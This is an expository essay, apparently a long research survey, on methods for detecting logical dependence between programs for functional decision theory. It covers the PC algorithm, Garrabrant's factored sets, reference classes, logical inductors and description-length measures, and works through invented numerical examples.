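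This graph implies that S and A are independent given L. But her credences also make L and A independent given S. Once she knows the sum, she knows whether it is large, so learning A's output cannot change her probability for L. The graph does not imply this independence, so faithfulness fails. It would fail whatever probabilities she gave to the four sums, so the failure does not depend on effects happening to cancel.

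The PC algorithm first finds that all three pairs are dependent. It then deletes the edge S–A, because S and A are independent given L, and the edge L–A, because L and A are independent given S. Only the edge S–L remains, so the graph implies that A's output is unrelated to the size of the sum, although PC's first round of tests found the two to be dependent.

No other graph would do better. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a similar example, where one variable is the average of several others, much as the temperature of a gas depends on the energies of its particles. In any causal graph, if S and A are separated given L, and L and A are separated given S, then A is separated from both together. Probabilities obey the same rule when every combination of values is possible. Here a sum of $100 never occurs with L = 1, so they need not obey it.

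An analyst can at least notice this kind of failure, because no graph is faithful and the graph PC returns contradicts one of its own tests. When every output was constant, the empty graph was faithful, so nothing seemed wrong.

### Two copies and one forecast

The same problem can remove the edge between A and the predictor, P. Suppose the agent has her earlier credences, on which B always matches A, and P's forecast matches A's output with probability 0.9. The forecast then shares 0.53 bits of information with each output. But once she knows either output, the other adds no information about the forecast, so PC deletes both A–P and B–P.

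An agent who trusts this graph will take both boxes. If she had left her twin out of the analysis, PC would have kept the edge between A and P.

Even if she realises that an edge is missing, her credences don't show where it belongs. They fit a graph in which P depends on A just as well as one in which P depends on B. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *Saving Time* raises the same difficulty about graphs that contain two copies of a variable, since we can swap the copies. In Filan's interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant said that it makes no sense to ask which of two copies a third variable depends on.

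A little doubt would break the tie. Suppose she is only 99.9% sure that B matches A, and thinks that any mismatch would have nothing to do with P. She still learns nothing about the forecast from B's output once she knows A's, but A's output now carries 0.0025 bits about the forecast that B's does not. An ideal test would correctly keep A–P and delete B–P. But the slip in her credence about C, described earlier, produced a false dependence of 0.03 bits, more than ten times as large, so any cut-off that removed that false dependence would also remove A–P.

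### Repairs that keep the graph

Garrabrant's criticism of Pearl's methods does not apply to data from interventions, and ENCO did well on such data even when many variables were deterministic. But nobody can intervene on a logical fact, so a method for finding logical dependence has to work from the probabilities alone.

One repair replaces d-separation, the standard rule for reading independences off a graph, with a variant called D-separation, with a capital D. This variant allows some variables to be exact functions of their parents and treats such a variable as known once its parents are known. Garrabrant and colleagues state that D-separation still does not cover their example. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) describes it more favourably, as capturing the independences that follow when a graph contains deterministic variables. The two assessments are hard to reconcile,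 although Mayer is an author of both works.

Mayer also points out that D-separation ignores which function relates the variables. Suppose P's forecast is A's output, reversed if P makes an error. D-separation can use the fact that A's output and the error together determine the forecast, but it does not use the fact that A's output and the forecast together determine the error. It also requires someone to draw the graph and mark the exact relations in advance.

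A second repair is to test for information equivalence. Two variables are information equivalent with respect to a third if knowing either one makes the other irrelevant to the third, as with A and B for P. An analyst who checks for this before deleting edges can keep either A–P or B–P, so P stays connected, but she needs some other reason to choose between them. Preferring the simpler relation would work for S and L, since she can describe how A depends on L with two probabilities but would need four to describe how it depends on S. This doesn't help with exact copies, because their relations to P are equally simple.

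An exact linear relation sometimes indicates which variable is derived from the others. Suppose a shop's daily takings are the sum of its morning and afternoon takings. The same equation also gives the morning takings as the total minus the afternoon takings. But if the morning and afternoon takings are independent of each other, and both are correlated with the total, it is natural to conclude that the total is derived from them. This argument needs at least two independent sources of variation. If B is an exact copy of A, there is only one source, so "B equals A" can still be read in either direction.

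### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant's own solution extends this reasoning to functions of any kind, without using a graph. It starts with a finite set of possibilities and treats every question about them as a variable, whereas Pearl's methods start with a list of variables that someone has chosen.

For A and P there are four possibilities, one for each pair of outputs. Consider three questions about them:

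- X: what does A output?
- Y: what does P forecast?
- V: does P err, so that the two outputs differ?

The answers to any two of these questions settle the third. Exact relations are therefore part of the framework from the start.

A factorization is a set of questions for which every combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility. X and V form a factorization. The answers "A outputs 1" and "P errs", for example, leave only the possibility in which A outputs 1 and P forecasts 0. A factored set is a set of possibilities together with a factorization, whose questions are called its factors. In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant describes the factors as independent sources of randomness from which everything else is built.

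Three definitions do the work that arrows do in a graph:

- The history of a question is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle it.
- Two questions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- One question comes before another if the second question's history contains the whole of the first's. It comes strictly before if the second history also contains something more.

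Four possibilities can be factored in four ways, and each gives a different account of A and P:

| Factors | History of X | History of Y | History of V | Which comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and V | X | X, V | V | A's output |
| Y and V | Y, V | Y | V | P's forecast |
| X and Y | X | Y | X, Y | neither |
| "Which of the four is it?" | the single factor | the single factor | the single factor | neither |

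Histories can grow when the agent learns something. If two coins land independently, the history of each result contains only that coin. But if she learns that the coins match, she can infer either result from the other, so the history of each now contains both coins. The general definition therefore requires that, among the remaining possibilities, the factors in a history still vary freely with respect to all factors outside it. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if their histories share no factor, whatever the answer to Z.

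The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets is that X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when they are independent given Z in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. An analyst can therefore infer orthogonality from an independence, unless the independence is a coincidence of the particular probabilities.

Factored sets can handle the earlier example with S, L and A. Once the agent knows S, L has only one possible answer, so L's history is empty and cannot overlap with A's. The factored set therefore implies the independence that no graph could accommodate.

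### Inferring which output comes first

*Saving Time* suggests that Newcomb's problem is confusing partly because we want to place the decision before the filling of the boxes, although physically it comes after. There may be a "logical" time as well as a physical one, but the post says we don't know how to learn it. Garrabrant's simplest example of inference, which uses two bits, suggests a way to learn it.

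The example is abstract, and the following application to A and P is not Garrabrant's. Suppose the agent's credence that A outputs 1 is 0.3, and she thinks P errs with probability 0.1 whatever A outputs. X is then independent of V. Y is not, because P forecasts 1 with probability 0.34, and 21% of those forecasts are errors, against 5% of forecasts of 0. If she treats X and V as orthogonal, she can show that A's output comes strictly before the forecast:

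1. The answers to Y and V settle X, so every factor in X's history is in the history of Y or V.
2. X and V are orthogonal, so none of the factors in X's history is in V's. They must all be in Y's.
3. By the same reasoning with X and V swapped, all the factors in V's history are also in Y's.
4. P might or might not err, so V's history contains at least one factor. That factor is in Y's history but not in X's.

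The proof applies to every factored set that fits these facts, including those with factors the agent has never thought of. She can use it to infer the direction, which she could not do from mutual information. The proof also doesn't need a separate variable for the source of P's errors, since she can work out V from the two outputs.

The proof does need the predictor's errors to be equally likely whatever A outputs. The predictor from the previous section, which may have a bug that makes it output 0 every time, errs only when A outputs 1. No two of X, Y and V are then independent, and the proof cannot start unless she adds the bug as a variable. For larger problems, Garrabrant did not know whether any algorithm could always decide which orderings follow from a given list of independences.

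### A credence of one half

Now suppose her credence that A outputs 1 is 0.5, as in the previous section. P forecasts 1 half the time, and 10% of its forecasts are errors whether it forecasts 1 or 0. Y is therefore independent of V, and so is X.

No factored set can explain both independences by orthogonality. X and Y together determine V, so V's history can contain only factors from theirs. If V were orthogonal to both, its history would be empty, and it would be certain whether P errs. But she gives an error a probability of 0.1. If she dismisses one of the independences as a coincidence, her credences fit two choices of factors equally well. She can choose X and V, which puts A's output first, or Y and V, which puts the forecast first.

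The difficulty begins before her credence reaches 0.5 exactly:

| Credence that A outputs 1 | Forecasts of 1 that are errors | Forecasts of 0 that are errors | Mutual information between forecast and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 5% | 0.04 bits |
| 0.4 | 14% | 7% | 0.01 bits |
| 0.49 | 10.4% | 9.6% | 0.0001 bits |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The inferred order depends on the last column being above zero. At a credence of 0.4, its value is already below the 0.03 bits of false dependence that a reasoning error could produce.

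Garrabrant identifies a more extreme version of this problem as a major obstacle to inferring logical causality. His example is the uniform distribution on four possibilities, which would describe A and P if P were also wrong half the time. Each of the three questions is then independent of each of the other two, but not of the pair. Orthogonality can't behave this way, since a question that shares no factor with Y or V shares none with the pair. Garrabrant expects logical inductors to produce this distribution often, at least approximately. He considers factored sets much closer to inferring logical causality than Pearl's methods, but "still far from ready".

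One can reasonably ignore the problem for a physical process, because few real frequencies are exactly one half, just as few causal effects cancel exactly. But a reasoner with no information either way has good reason to assign a probability of 0.5. Garrabrant tells Filan that such probabilities count as coincidences in both his framework and Pearl's. He suggests adding symmetries to a factored set, such as a rule that two of its factors are interchangeable, so that equal probabilities would be part of the structure. He does not expect the fundamental theorem to hold for such sets in its present form.

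### Factored space models

*Factored Space Models* restates the theory in terms closer to ordinary causal modelling and renames orthogonality "structural independence". Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn any causal graph into a factored space model with the same independences and ancestor relations among the original variables. Not every factored space model can be turned into a causal graph in this way, so the new models can represent more than graphs can.

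They also prove that if an independence holds throughout even a small region of the distributions in which the factors are independent, it holds in all of them and is structural. This helps to identify coincidences. For example, with two fair coins, the first coin's result is independent of whether the coins match. This independence disappears if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, but the two coins remain independent of each other whatever their biases.

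An agent with a credence of 0.5 cannot use this result to find the factors by changing her credences slightly and seeing which independence survives. The theorem only covers changes that keep the factors independent, so she would have to know the factors already to choose such a change. These changes preserve the independence of X and V if those are the factors, or of Y and V if those are.

She could instead wait for her credences to change as she learns more. Suppose she starts at 0.5 and then finds evidence about one of the two outputs:

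| What the evidence is about | Credence that A outputs 1 | Credence that P forecasts 1 | What is independent of P's error | Inferred order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's output | 0.3 | 0.34 | A's output | A's output first |
| P's forecast | 0.34 | 0.3 | the forecast | forecast first |

In the second row, someone who lifted the opaque box might have told her that it felt light. She would then infer that the forecast comes before her decision, although P still works by analysing A's code. The order she infers depends on which output she happened to learn about, and the relation between the programs is the same in both cases.

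Mayer extends the theory to infinitely many factors, which matters for logical inductors because they eventually assign a probability to every sentence of a formal language. Garrabrant had warned that the fundamental theorem would probably fail with infinitely many factors. If infinitely many independent coins are tossed, whether they all land heads is always independent of whether they all land tails, because at least one of these events has probability zero. Yet both depend on every coin. Mayer proves a version of the theorem by fixing a reference distribution and ignoring differences that have probability zero in it. The theory also yields a causal direction in a toy example, but Mayer describes the work as a first step towards better methods of causal discovery.

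### What a history leaves out

Suppose the agent has found the right factored set for the five programs. The set's factors are L (whether the sum in x is large), R (whether some other consideration reverses A's usual response to the sum), V (whether P errs) and K (whether the number of characters in x is even).

| Program | History of its output | Contains A's history? |
|---|---|---|
| A | L, R | |
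| B | L, R | yes |
| P | L, R, V | yes |
| E | L | no |
| C | K | no |

A functional decision theorist wants this grouping, but a program can come after A's output without depending on it. Another program might never read A, but check L and R itself and output 1 only if the sum is large and R does not apply. Its history is the same as A's, so the test would group it with B and P. A functional decision theorist would group it with E, because it only responds to the same features of x.

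The agent also needs to know what would happen if A output 0. Garrabrant calls a question counterfactable if its answer settles every factor in its history. A's output is not counterfactable here, because an output of 0 could mean that the sum is small or that R applies. Garrabrant also gives a weaker condition for when the agent only cares about a particular fact. She may then set A's output if, given that output, the factors in its history provide no further information about the fact.

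P's forecast meets this condition because it depends only on A's output and V. E's output does not, because E would output 0 if the sum were small but 1 if R applied. She faced the same choice when deciding which fact to give up to suppose that A output 0. Functional decision theory requires E's output to stay as it is, but the factored set does not imply that it would.

B's output has the same history as A's and the same value in every possibility the agent considers, so the two are a single variable. Garrabrant accepts this consequence. He tells Filan that a perfectly predicted choice and its prediction are also, roughly, one variable at one point in logical time. Treating A's and B's outputs as one variable suits functional decision theory, since setting A's output then also sets B's.

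However, the framework treats variables that carry the same information as the same variable. If R could never apply, the size of the sum would completely determine A's output, and E's output would be the same variable. The agent then could not distinguish her twin from a program that merely checks the sum.

Once she has run A, the only remaining possibilities are those in which A outputs 1. The question of what A outputs then has a single answer and an empty history. By Garrabrant's definitions, this question comes before every other question, including what C outputs, and is orthogonal to all of them.

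## Comparing programs across many inputs

Once an agent has run A on x and seen a 1, she can learn nothing more from that output. But she can run A on other inputs, and on some of them it will output 0. So she could draw decision problems at random, run all five programs on each, and treat A(x), B(x), P(x), E(x) and C(x) as variables.

The rows of her table are separate observations, unlike her credences. She can also choose the inputs, whereas she could not choose A's output. Any input could have been different, and changing it doesn't change any of the programs. Mooij and colleagues count any outside disturbance of a system as an intervention, even if it doesn't set one variable to an exact value. A new input is an intervention in this sense.

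### A table of 1,000 inputs

As before, A usually outputs 1 when the sum of money is large and 0 when it is small, but another consideration sometimes reverses this. Suppose the sum is large in half of 1,000 inputs, and the other consideration applies to 100 of them, 50 with large sums and 50 with small ones. E uses only the sum, so it differs from A on those 100. P reads A's code and also differs from A on 100 inputs, but these make up 10% of the inputs with each combination of the two features.

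| Program | Rows in which it matches A | G | Outputs 0 in the 500 rows where A does | Outputs 0 in the 50 of those rows with a large sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1,000 | 1,386 | 500 | 50 |
| P | 900 | 736 | 450 | 45 |
| E | 900 | 736 | 450 | 0 |
| C | 508 | 0.3 | 254 | 25 |

With a threshold of 3.84, the G test finds that B, P and E depend on A and that C does not. This is better than a table of runs on x alone, which showed no dependence. But P and E get the same score.

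The test also works despite differences in notation. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign only when ours would not. He argues that whether it runs the same algorithm as ours depends on how we read the sign. A copy of A that wrote 0 for 1 and 1 for 0 would not match A in any row, but its G would be 1,386, the same as B's.

The last two columns show the results when the agent uses the table to ask what the other programs would do if A output 0 on x. She no longer has to suppose anything impossible, because A outputs 0 in 500 rows. But the sum is small in 450 of those rows, and in x it is large. Among the 50 rows with a large sum, E never outputs 0 and P outputs 0 in 45, which is the answer a functional decision theorist wants.

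She got this answer because she knew which feature to hold fixed. The program described earlier, which checks both features without reading A, would have the same numbers as B in every column. To distinguish it from B, she would also have to hold the second feature fixed, but then A never outputs 0 in the rows that resemble x.

The input is a common cause of all five outputs. P reads A's code but not its output, and B runs on its own machine, so the correct causal graph has an arrow from the input to each program and none between programs. The standard test for a common cause is to condition on it. Here that means looking only at rows with the same input, where every output is constant and G is 0 again. A perfect causal discovery method would therefore report that A's output affects none of the others. (PC might not even get that far, because the outputs are exact functions of the input,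 and such relations can make it delete true edges.)

### Changing the program instead of the input

We can also keep x fixed and vary the program in A's place. Casper's *Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* uses this idea to define subjunctive dependence. Under this definition, a prediction depends on an agent to the extent that it uses correlations that would hold for any choice of the agent's source code. The eye-colour predictor's forecast does not depend on the agent in this sense, because changing the agent's code can make the forecast wrong without changing the agent's eyes.

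To apply this to the five programs, an experimenter could install 1,000 different programs in A's place, one after another, and let P read each before it forecasts. P's forecasts would follow the installed programs, while E and C would output 1 every time. The experiment therefore separates P from E, but it wrongly groups B with E, because B still runs the original code. The code patch failed in the same way.

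The definition also applies to predictors who never see any code. MacAskill notes that one predictor might rely on the fact that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, while another might rely on how the agent has acted before. He thinks functional decision theorists would have to two-box against most such predictors, even though one-boxing in Newcomb's problem was a main attraction of their theory. Casper's definition treats these two predictors differently. Giving the agent a different program would not change its nationality, but if the agent had run that program from the start, the program would also have produced the past behaviour that the second predictor studies.

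However, a forecast can depend on a program's text without depending on its output. The first reply to Casper's post describes a being called Alpha, who rewards only agents whose code picks the first option in alphabetical order and punishes agents who reach the same choice by another method. Replacing the code changes what Alpha does even when the choice stays the same.

An experimenter can partly control for this by testing whether the forecast depends on the installed programs' outputs. Suppose a crude predictor forecasts 1 whenever the code contains the word "cooperate". If that word is equally common in programs that output 1 and programs that output 0, the test will correctly find no dependence. But if cooperative programmers like to use the word, so that it is more common in programs that output 1, the crude predictor will look like P. The experimenter can rename everything in a program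 and see whether the forecast changes, but she still has to decide which programs to install.

The same reply includes the objection that an agent chooses the outputs of a fixed algorithm, not the algorithm itself. On that view, the 1,000 installed programs are 1,000 other agents, and their results apply to A only if A resembles them in the right way.

### From many inputs to one decision

MacAskill describes a predictor with a failure rate of one in a trillion trillion, and Casper asks what class of cases that rate refers to. If nearly everyone makes the same choice, a predictor can have an excellent record by always forecasting that choice, without any insight into the individual people.

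This is the reference class problem, in which the probability of a statement can change with the class one assigns it to. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. Roth and Tolbert (2025) discuss an example in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, where 10 of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo paid. Of the spectators, 10 are Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 are Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether one counts him as a spectator, a Scout or a Canadian.

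These figures are enough to show that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one payer must belong to both groups, and only Alfred does. Someone who hasn't noticed this is like an agent who has A's code but hasn't run it. The answer is already fixed, and the class frequencies are a temporary estimate to use until she works it out.

The choice of class can change her decision. Suppose she knows that P reads A's code, and she wants to know how reliable P's forecast on x will be. P matched A on 40 of the 100 longest inputs and on 49 of the 50 that mention a predictor. Her problem is long and mentions a predictor, but no input in the sample has both features.

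| Class | P matches A | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| long inputs | 40% | $400,000 | $601,000 |
| inputs that mention a predictor | 98% | $980,000 | $21,000 |

The sample can also create a dependence. Suppose that in every input the sum is either $50 or $1,000,000 and the rest of the text has a fixed length. The larger sum is seven characters longer, so it changes whether the character count is odd or even. C only counts characters, but it now tracks the sum as exactly as E does, so the G test will connect C to A.

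Even perfect agreement on a well-chosen sample doesn't show that two programs agree on every input. An opponent might run A's code with one added line that makes it output 0 if the input is x. Unless x is in the sample, this opponent will match A in all 1,000 rows. From those rows the agent can be 95% confident that the two programs differ on fewer than 0.3% of inputs of the kind sampled, but she can't tell which ones. If the input is x and she cooperates because she treats this opponent as her twin, she gets 0 instead of the 1 she would have got by defecting.

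The opposite case is just as easy to construct. A program might count characters on every input except x, where it runs A's code. The table would group this program with C, although it computes its decision the same way A does in the one game she is about to play.

If she can run the first opponent on x, she will see the effect of the extra line and won't need the sample. Running the second on x would only show a match, which could also happen by chance. To rely on the sample, she has to assume that x resembles the sampled inputs in whatever way matters. This is the exchangeability that Dawid requires of patients in a trial. She can't test this assumption by collecting more rows from other inputs.

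Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks for someone who makes many predictions. Suppose two models of P's reliability both fit the data but often disagree. The analyst can then sample from the many inputs on which they disagree and find that at least one model is wrong there. The analyst corrects that model and repeats the comparison until the two rarely differ. An agent who faces thousands of similar problems, and cares about her average result, can therefore get good estimates of how often P will match her. But the two models may still disagree on a small fraction of inputs, and x may be one of them. Better estimates also wouldn't distinguish P from E, since both may be perfectly predictable.

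### Formal theories of logical facts as members of a class

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, makes the class part of the definition of a logical probability. The opening example is a bet on whether the number on a number plate, 7614829, is prime. About 6% of numbers of that size are prime. This number is odd, which doubles the figure to 12%. It is not divisible by 3, which raises the figure to 18%, or by 5, which raises it to about 22%.

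Each check places the number in a narrower class, but narrowing the class doesn't steadily bring the estimate closer to the truth. The number isn't divisible by 7 either, which raises the probability that it is prime to 26%. Each further failed division raises the probability again until one tries 271, when it drops to zero because the number is 271 × 28,099.

For Kosoy, a problem consists of a question together with a probability distribution over the cases it might concern. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer for case x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator Q, which must run in polynomial time, is optimal if no rival R that also runs in polynomial time does noticeably better on average:

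E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(R(x) − f(x))²] + ε,

where ε becomes negligible as the problems grow. Under suitable conditions, such estimates are well calibrated, so among cases that get an estimate near 22%, about 22% of the answers are yes. When one can efficiently generate cases along with roughly correct answers, Kosoy also shows how to build an optimal estimator, in a somewhat looser sense. One runs every program up to a certain length on the sample and keeps the one with the smallest error.

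An agent could use this method to estimate whether P matches A on inputs that are too hard to run, after practising on easier inputs drawn from the right distribution. Kosoy's theory also gives conditional estimates, such as the probability that B outputs 0 given that A does, provided that A outputs 0 often enough. These estimates remain defined after the agent has run A on x. But they describe the cases in which A outputs 0, as the fourth column of the table did, and the agent has to choose the distribution herself.

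Logical inductors work with sequences instead of distributions. *Logical Induction* defines what it means for a sequence of statements to look random to the inductor. Take any rule that gives the nth statement a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, where the weights have an infinite sum and an efficient procedure can calculate them from n and the market's prices. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such rule,

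(sum of the weights of the true statements so far) / (sum of all the weights so far) → p.

The theorem applies to a sequence of statements that can each be proved or disproved and are quick to write down. If, roughly, no efficient rule can pick out a subsequence in which statements are true more or less often than p, then the probability the inductor assigns to the nth statement on day n approaches p. The probability of each statement still goes to 0 or 1 eventually, when the inductor learns whether it is true.

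This covers P's matches with A if P's errors are unpredictable. E, however, errs exactly when the second consideration applies. If that is easy to check, the inductor will learn to assign "E matches A on problem n" a probability near 0 in those cases and near 1 in the others. It can then distinguish this P from this E, but only by the pattern of their errors. A predictor that read A's code but overlooked the second consideration would make the same errors as E.

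The definition also excludes some sequences that nobody can predict. *Logical Induction* describes one whose statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a distant digit of pi decides whether a whole block is true or false. Each block is about nine times as long as all the earlier ones together, so at least 90% of the statements so far are true at the end of a true block, and at most 10% are at the end of a false one. The frequency therefore never converges. A stronger version of the theorem handles this by considering only weights spread thinly enough for answers to arrive in between. The price then approaches 50 cents. An agent whose 1,000 inputs all came from a few designers should be similarly careful, because she may have only a few independent observations.

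The statement that a program outputs 17 on input 32 belongs to a sequence in which the input varies, another in which the claimed output varies, and many more. The theorems apply to all of these sequences, so an inductor doesn't have to pick one class for the statement. But like the inductor's other guarantees, the theorems don't ensure that it assigns a good probability to the agent's statement about x on the day she has to decide.

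### Following the steps of a computation

Some critics of functional decision theory think that dependence between logical facts is the wrong thing to look for, and that dependence between the steps of a computation is much easier to define. A run of a program is a series of steps that each calculate a value from earlier ones, so it is a causal model with a known equation for every variable. A programmer can pause the run, overwrite one value, let the program continue and see what changes.

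Suppose P forecasts by simulating A. At some step, P's memory holds the simulated output, 1. If the programmer changes it to 0, P forecasts 0. E compares the sum with $1,000 and C counts characters, but neither has a step that holds A's output. So this method distinguishes P from E and C while x stays fixed, without a sample or impossible suppositions.

Like the code patch, it doesn't connect runs on different machines, such as A's and B's, or P's simulation and the agent's own run. To connect them, someone has to add a rule that the same calculation must give the same result wherever it occurs, and decide which calculations count as the same. For example, one program may square 7 by multiplying 7 by 7 and another by adding the first seven odd numbers, so both get 49 but by different steps.

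A predictor may also forecast A's output without simulating A, for example by searching for a proof that A outputs 1. The steps of that search don't resemble the steps of A. The first value in the predictor's memory that corresponds to A's output may be the proof's conclusion, which is already the forecast. A programmer who overwrites that value learns only that the predictor's report depends on its conclusion.

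## Dependence between single objects measured by description length

A teacher who receives two identical essays suspects copying without needing to see more pairs. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) builds a theory of causal discovery on this kind of inference. The theory compares single objects, so it needs no sample, no probabilities and nothing that varies. An agent who has already run A on x might therefore still be able to use the theory.

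### The length of the shortest description

Suppose a string s of 0s and 1s describes an object. The string's Kolmogorov complexity, K(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million 0s has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because hardly any such records can be printed by a much shorter program.

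K(s, t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both s and t. The algorithmic mutual information of s and t is

I(s : t) = K(s) + K(t) − K(s, t),

which is the number of bits one saves by describing the two together. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a constant, however long the strings are, so equations about K hold only up to a constant.

Janzing and Schölkopf imagine that two people each write down 1,000 binary digits, and both write 1100100100001111110... These are the binary digits of pi. A short program can print them, so K(s), K(t) and K(s, t) are all small, and so is I(s : t). Both people could easily have thought of pi independently. If the digits followed no rule, each of the three complexities would be about 1,000 bits, so I(s : t) would also be about 1,000 bits, and we could infer that the two people had communicated.

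In this theory, a large I(s : t) is evidence that one object influenced the other or that something else influenced both. Janzing and Schölkopf extend this from pairs to graphs with an algorithmic Markov condition, under which an object shares no algorithmic information with its non-effects, given the shortest description of its direct causes. For example, if two students copy from the same web page, their essays share a great deal, but someone who has the page can't shorten the description of one essay by reading the other. If the essays also share a long passage that isn't on the page, a graph that connects them only through the page is missing a link.

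This theory can reveal a link that statistical tests miss. Suppose two machines each print the same long, irregular string. If an analyst treats each pair of digits as a row in a table, an independence test will detect a strong dependence. If she instead treats each whole string as the value of a variable that never changes, the test will detect nothing, as with the table full of 1s. Janzing and Schölkopf infer a link in both cases because the match needs an explanation, perhaps that the same engineer designed both machines.

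### Outputs and source code

The outputs of A and B on x are single bits. K(1) and the length of the shortest program that prints two 1s are both small constants. Any difference between these lengths is too small to be meaningful in the theory, so the measure gives no information about the outputs of B, P, E or C.

Longer outputs would not always help. If Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators added the same pair of thousand-digit numbers, a short program could compute the answer from those numbers. Given the numbers, the two displays therefore share almost no information. This is the right result for someone looking for a common past, since the displays would match even if aliens had built the second calculator. But under functional decision theory, this match is a dependence. The measure is designed to ignore matches that a simple rule explains, and many logical dependences are of that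 kind.

Source code is longer and usually more complex. The texts of A and B are identical, so they share all their information, which is good evidence of a common origin. It is much weaker evidence about how their outputs are related:

| Opponent | Text it shares with A | Output on x | Output if A's function gave 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | all | 1 | 0 |
| A's code with the final output reversed | nearly all | 0 | 1 |
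| A's code with "output 1 and stop" as a new first line | nearly all | 1 | 1 |
| P | perhaps none | 1 | 0 |
| C, built with the same software library as A | the library | 1 | 1 |

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent should cooperate with B but defect against the reversed program and the program that always outputs 1. Defecting gets her 3 against either of them, while cooperating gets her 0 against the reversed program and 2 against the other. Yet all three programs share nearly the same amount of text with A. P may share none, because it reads A's code from a file.

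The agent could deal with C's shared library by treating it as background. Janzing and Schölkopf give the example of two unrelated people whose genomes are very similar because both are human. Given a description of the typical human genome, any further similarity is a sign that they are related. In the same way, A and C share nothing more once the agent takes the library as given. But if A's decision code were published and widely used, she might count that as background too, and then A and B would also share nothing more. Janzing and Schölkopf accept that causal links are relative to background information.

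Two programs can also compute the same function with very different code, which the measure can detect in theory. Either program's text is enough to compute the function's outputs on a long standard list of problems, so the two texts share at least about as much information as those outputs contain. That amount could be large for a complicated function, but it is close to zero for a rule as simple as "output 1 if the sum is more than $1,000", as with the digits of pi.

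No program can calculate K for every string, so researchers use substitutes such as compression software. An analyst compresses two files separately and then together, and compares the sizes. Janzing and Schölkopf cite work that estimated the information shared by two genetic sequences in this way. Compression would easily reveal B's relation to A, but probably not that of a copy of A whose code someone had deliberately scrambled. Similarly, an encrypted text can be closely related to the original, but if the cipher is good, no efficient test reveals the relation without the key.

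The substitutes can also indicate dependence where there is none. An analyst who finds a short program that turns s into t may think the strings share information, when both follow some simple rule she hasn't noticed. Janzing and Schölkopf conclude that one can establish neither dependence nor independence with certainty.

### Proofs that share steps

*Operationalizing FDT* applies the idea to proofs. Besides the proposals based on credences, the post suggests that two logical facts are dependent when their shortest proofs share structure. Let L(F) be the length of the shortest proof of F. The natural counterpart of algorithmic mutual information is then

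saving(F, G) = L(F) + L(G) − L(F and G).

A comment under the post compares the same three lengths. If F and G are unrelated, the shortest proof of both should be the two separate proofs, one after the other, so the saving is zero.

Suppose the shortest proof that A outputs 1 on x takes 1,000 lines, 300 of which evaluate the long formula for the sum of money. P simulates A, so the proof about P contains those 1,000 lines and 200 more. The proof about E contains the 300 lines that evaluate the formula and 20 more. Someone who has proved A's output can prove B's in another 10 lines by pointing out that A and B have the same code.

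| Program | Proof of its output | Joint proof with A's output | Saving | Saving if the sum is already known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1,000 lines | 1,010 | 990 | 690 |
| P | 1,200 lines | 1,200 | 1,000 | 700 |
| E | 320 lines | 1,020 | 300 | 0 |
| C | 400 lines | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |

With these invented figures, the savings give the same grouping as the agent's credences did before she ran A. But the savings don't change when she runs A, so she doesn't have to forget anything. The post's author considers this the proposal's great advantage, but would want to check that the resulting graphs match intuitions about logical causality.

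The proposal has to use the length of proofs, because their Kolmogorov complexity adds nothing to that of the statements:

1. A short program can take any provable statement F, list all possible proofs in order of length, check each one, and stop at the first that proves F. So the shortest proof of F contains no information beyond F itself, up to a constant.
2. The last line of the proof is F, so anyone who has the proof also has F.
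3. The proof and the statement therefore contain the same information, up to a constant, and two proofs share only as much as the two statements do.

If a formal theory proves a statement, the shortest proof in that theory has about the same Kolmogorov complexity as the statement, because a short program can search for the proof and Kolmogorov complexity does not count the time the search takes. This applies to Fermat's last theorem if some formal theory proves it, even though the theorem fits on one line and its published proof takes more than 100 pages. Comparing the complexity of proofs about A and B therefore amounts to comparing the statements "A outputs 1 on x" and "B outputs 1 on x". If these statements include the programs' code, the agent is comparing source code again.

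### What proof length depends on

Proof length avoids this collapse, but it depends on the proof system, the set of axioms and rules that a proof may use. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (Krajíček, 2021) gives the example of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons. Formulas that express this principle need long proofs in a simple system called resolution, but have short proofs in an extended version of it. It is not known whether there is a proof system whose proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of every other system.

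An extreme choice of system can remove nearly all of the saving. Suppose someone adds "A outputs 1 on x" as an axiom. The axiom is true, so the system remains sound. The proof about A now takes one line and the proof about P takes 201, including that line, so the saving falls from 1,000 lines to 1. A rule could forbid axioms that state the answer so directly, but it is harder to say which general theorems about A's code should count as axioms. Changing the programming language also changes K, but by at most a constant that is the same for all objects, although this constant may be large compared with the description lengths of the two objects being studied.

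The post's footnote gives a looser version of the proposal, in which two facts are dependent if a proof of one helps in writing a proof of the other. The two versions can give different results. Suppose the shortest proofs of F and G are 100 lines each and share no steps, but a general theorem with a 120-line proof implies both. Proving F and G together then saves 80 lines, although the shortest proof of F doesn't help prove G.

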